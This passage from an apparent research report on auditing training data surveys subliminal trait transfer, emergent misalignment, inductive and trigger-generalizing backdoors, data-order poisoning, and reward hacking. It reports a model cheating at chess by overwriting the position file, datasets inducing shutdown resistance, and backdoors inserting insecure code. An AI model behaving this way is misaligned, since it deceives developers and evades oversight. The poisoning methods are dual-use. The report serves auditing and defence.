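*H* is the same for every *s*. *D* measures how differently the model writes under the two instructions, and is zero only if it writes the same way under both. The hidden instruction therefore gives the lowest loss. Their search program, SALVE, named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number data, and could find traits even in datasets that had failed to change a student. It also worked on real preference data that the researchers had selected to carry a trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley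 and Gultepe, 2026) found that the weight changes caused by such data correlate with the teacher's trait, which could lead to another test.

In the number experiments, SALVE had 10,000 examples from a single source, whereas a web corpus mixes text from many unnamed models. If the developer recorded which model wrote each synthetic document, and under what instructions, an auditor could group the documents by model, check for shared starting weights, and test each model for unwanted traits. This record would still not cover model-written text that other people had posted on the web.

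### Ordinary-looking data with unexpected results

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes their control experiment, in which presenting the same code as material for a security course largely removed the effect. The effect therefore depends on the context of the code as well as the code. An auditor who read the original dataset could spot the security flaws and still not expect the model to become hostile in conversation.

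The explanation is still disputed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that measured rates shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. One theory of the cause is that bad examples strengthen a character the model can already imitate. The persona study found a pattern of internal activity, present before fine-tuning, that was common to bad data from four unrelated fields. Blocking this pattern during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding it to a model without any fine-tuning produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

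If that theory is right, the effect of a dataset depends on the model as well as on the documents. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) supports this with an experiment in which the same insecure-code fine-tuning was applied to copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining, and made some more misaligned and others slightly safer. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict from a model's internal activity before fine-tuning how well aligned its answers would be afterward. An auditor therefore can't declare a dataset harmless for every model.

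Datasets that look less suspicious than insecure code can also have unexpected effects. In another of Betley and colleagues' experiments, training on outdated names for birds made a model behave as if it lived in the 19th century. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for such datasets. The search produced 6,575 of them, typically with about 150 ordinary-looking questions and answers, and each caused one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. Machine-learning researchers then read examples from 64 datasets and tried to predict the side effect. They were right in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A leading language model was right in 86%.

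The search favoured datasets whose effects are hard to predict, so these figures don't show how common such data is. But it does occur by accident. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a business-skills dataset had made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest, an effect that came to light only after the model's release.

Betley and colleagues also described inductive backdoors, in which the model infers the trigger or the behaviour without being trained on it directly. In one case they trained a model to act like the benevolent Terminator of the second film. When told the year was 1984, when the first film is set, the model adopted the goals of that film's murderous Terminator.

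*Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) measured how far a trigger can generalize beyond its training examples. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code when it saw signs that it was working with other AI agents, then tested it on five kinds of sign absent from the training data. A model trained on a wide range of signs inserted flaws in 97.6% of cases by one automated check and 66% by another. A model trained on a narrow range did so in 18.5% of cases by the first check. The wider dataset was also larger, which may explain some of the difference. Someone reading the training data could have found the flawed code, but a list of the triggers in that data would not have included the five new ones.

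Better provenance records would help little here, because the documents are what they appear to be. Extending the records to fine-tuning data would help more, because that is where all these experiments introduced the problem. A developer could then train a small model on each dataset and test it for side effects. Ye and colleagues' search tested datasets on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and many of them also affected larger models. A small trial can still miss effects that appear only in the full model or when datasets are combined. Later training also matters, because *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning can erase a behaviour that a model learned earlier.

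### Choosing the order of clean data

In 2021, Shumailov and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls only the order of clean training data can slow a model's learning or give it a backdoor. The attacker looks for ordinary examples whose average effect on the model's weights resembles that of a poisoned batch. Forging training logs relies on the same averaging. Shumailov and colleagues tested the attack on models much smaller than today's language models.

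The order of the training data leaves lasting differences in language models. The Pythia models in Tang and colleagues' second row started from the same weights and trained on the same data in different orders. They diverged enough that the median rise was 6.0 points, compared with 35.3 within a single model. This difference isn't harmful in itself, and it doesn't show that anyone could steer a large model by reordering its data.

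If a developer commits to the order of the training documents before training, a replay check will expose any batch that departs from it. But the developer may have chosen that order for its effect on the model. An auditor sees only a long list of document numbers, and a carefully chosen list can look as random as any other.

Deriving the order from a random seed makes a harmful order harder to produce, because the developer can only try different seeds rather than arrange individual batches. If one seed in a million gave a harmful order, a million attempts would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. The real share is unknown, and testing a seed properly requires training a model, so such a search may be impractical. Choi and colleagues' method still lets the developer attempt it, by choosing one of the numbers that determine the seed.

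A publicly random number, such as the result of a lottery drawn after the developer has committed to the documents, would remove that choice. The developer would then have only one attempt, unless it could abandon the run and wait for another draw. The same number could also determine the starting weights and the other random choices in training. This would prevent the tampering with randomness that Goldwasser and colleagues used to plant a backdoor in the weights.

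Public randomness can only determine how data is shuffled within a training stage. Developers deliberately put some data last, as Olmo 3's developers did with selected text and long documents, and an auditor has to judge their reasons.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Dubiński and colleagues also measured how often models cheat at chess. The model plays against a chess program and can win only by breaking the rules, for example by overwriting the file that stores the position. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model that the researchers had not altered, tried to cheat in 7 of 64 games (10.9%), though there is no sign that anyone planted the behaviour. With so few games, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 21%, and this setup encourages cheating.

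The researchers then strengthened this tendency in a teacher until it tried to cheat in nearly every game, and trained students on the teacher's number sequences and token probabilities. These students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with at most 7.3% for students of teachers without the tendency. A habit that nobody deliberately trained into a model could therefore spread to its sibling models, though the researchers had to strengthen this one first.

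The experiment doesn't show where the original 10.9% came from. The model may have generalised from accounts of cheating in its pretraining data. Reinforcement learning is another plausible source, because if a program accepts a coding answer that tampers with the tests, training makes similar answers more likely. Ye and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which reinforcement learning, like fine-tuning on narrow data, changed behaviour well outside the tasks it covered.

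A record of the pretraining corpus does not include such rewards. Two developers could start from the same pretrained model, with identical data records, and end up with different assistants because one developer's scoring program rewarded cheating and the other's didn't.

For the later stages, the developer would have to record the tasks, the scoring program, and the model's answers and their scores, adding the answers as training went on. An auditor who examined a random sample of a few hundred high-scoring answers would probably find cheating if it occurred in 1% of all such answers. But the auditor would still have to test the finished model to find out whether a habit of cheating on coding tests had spread to other situations.
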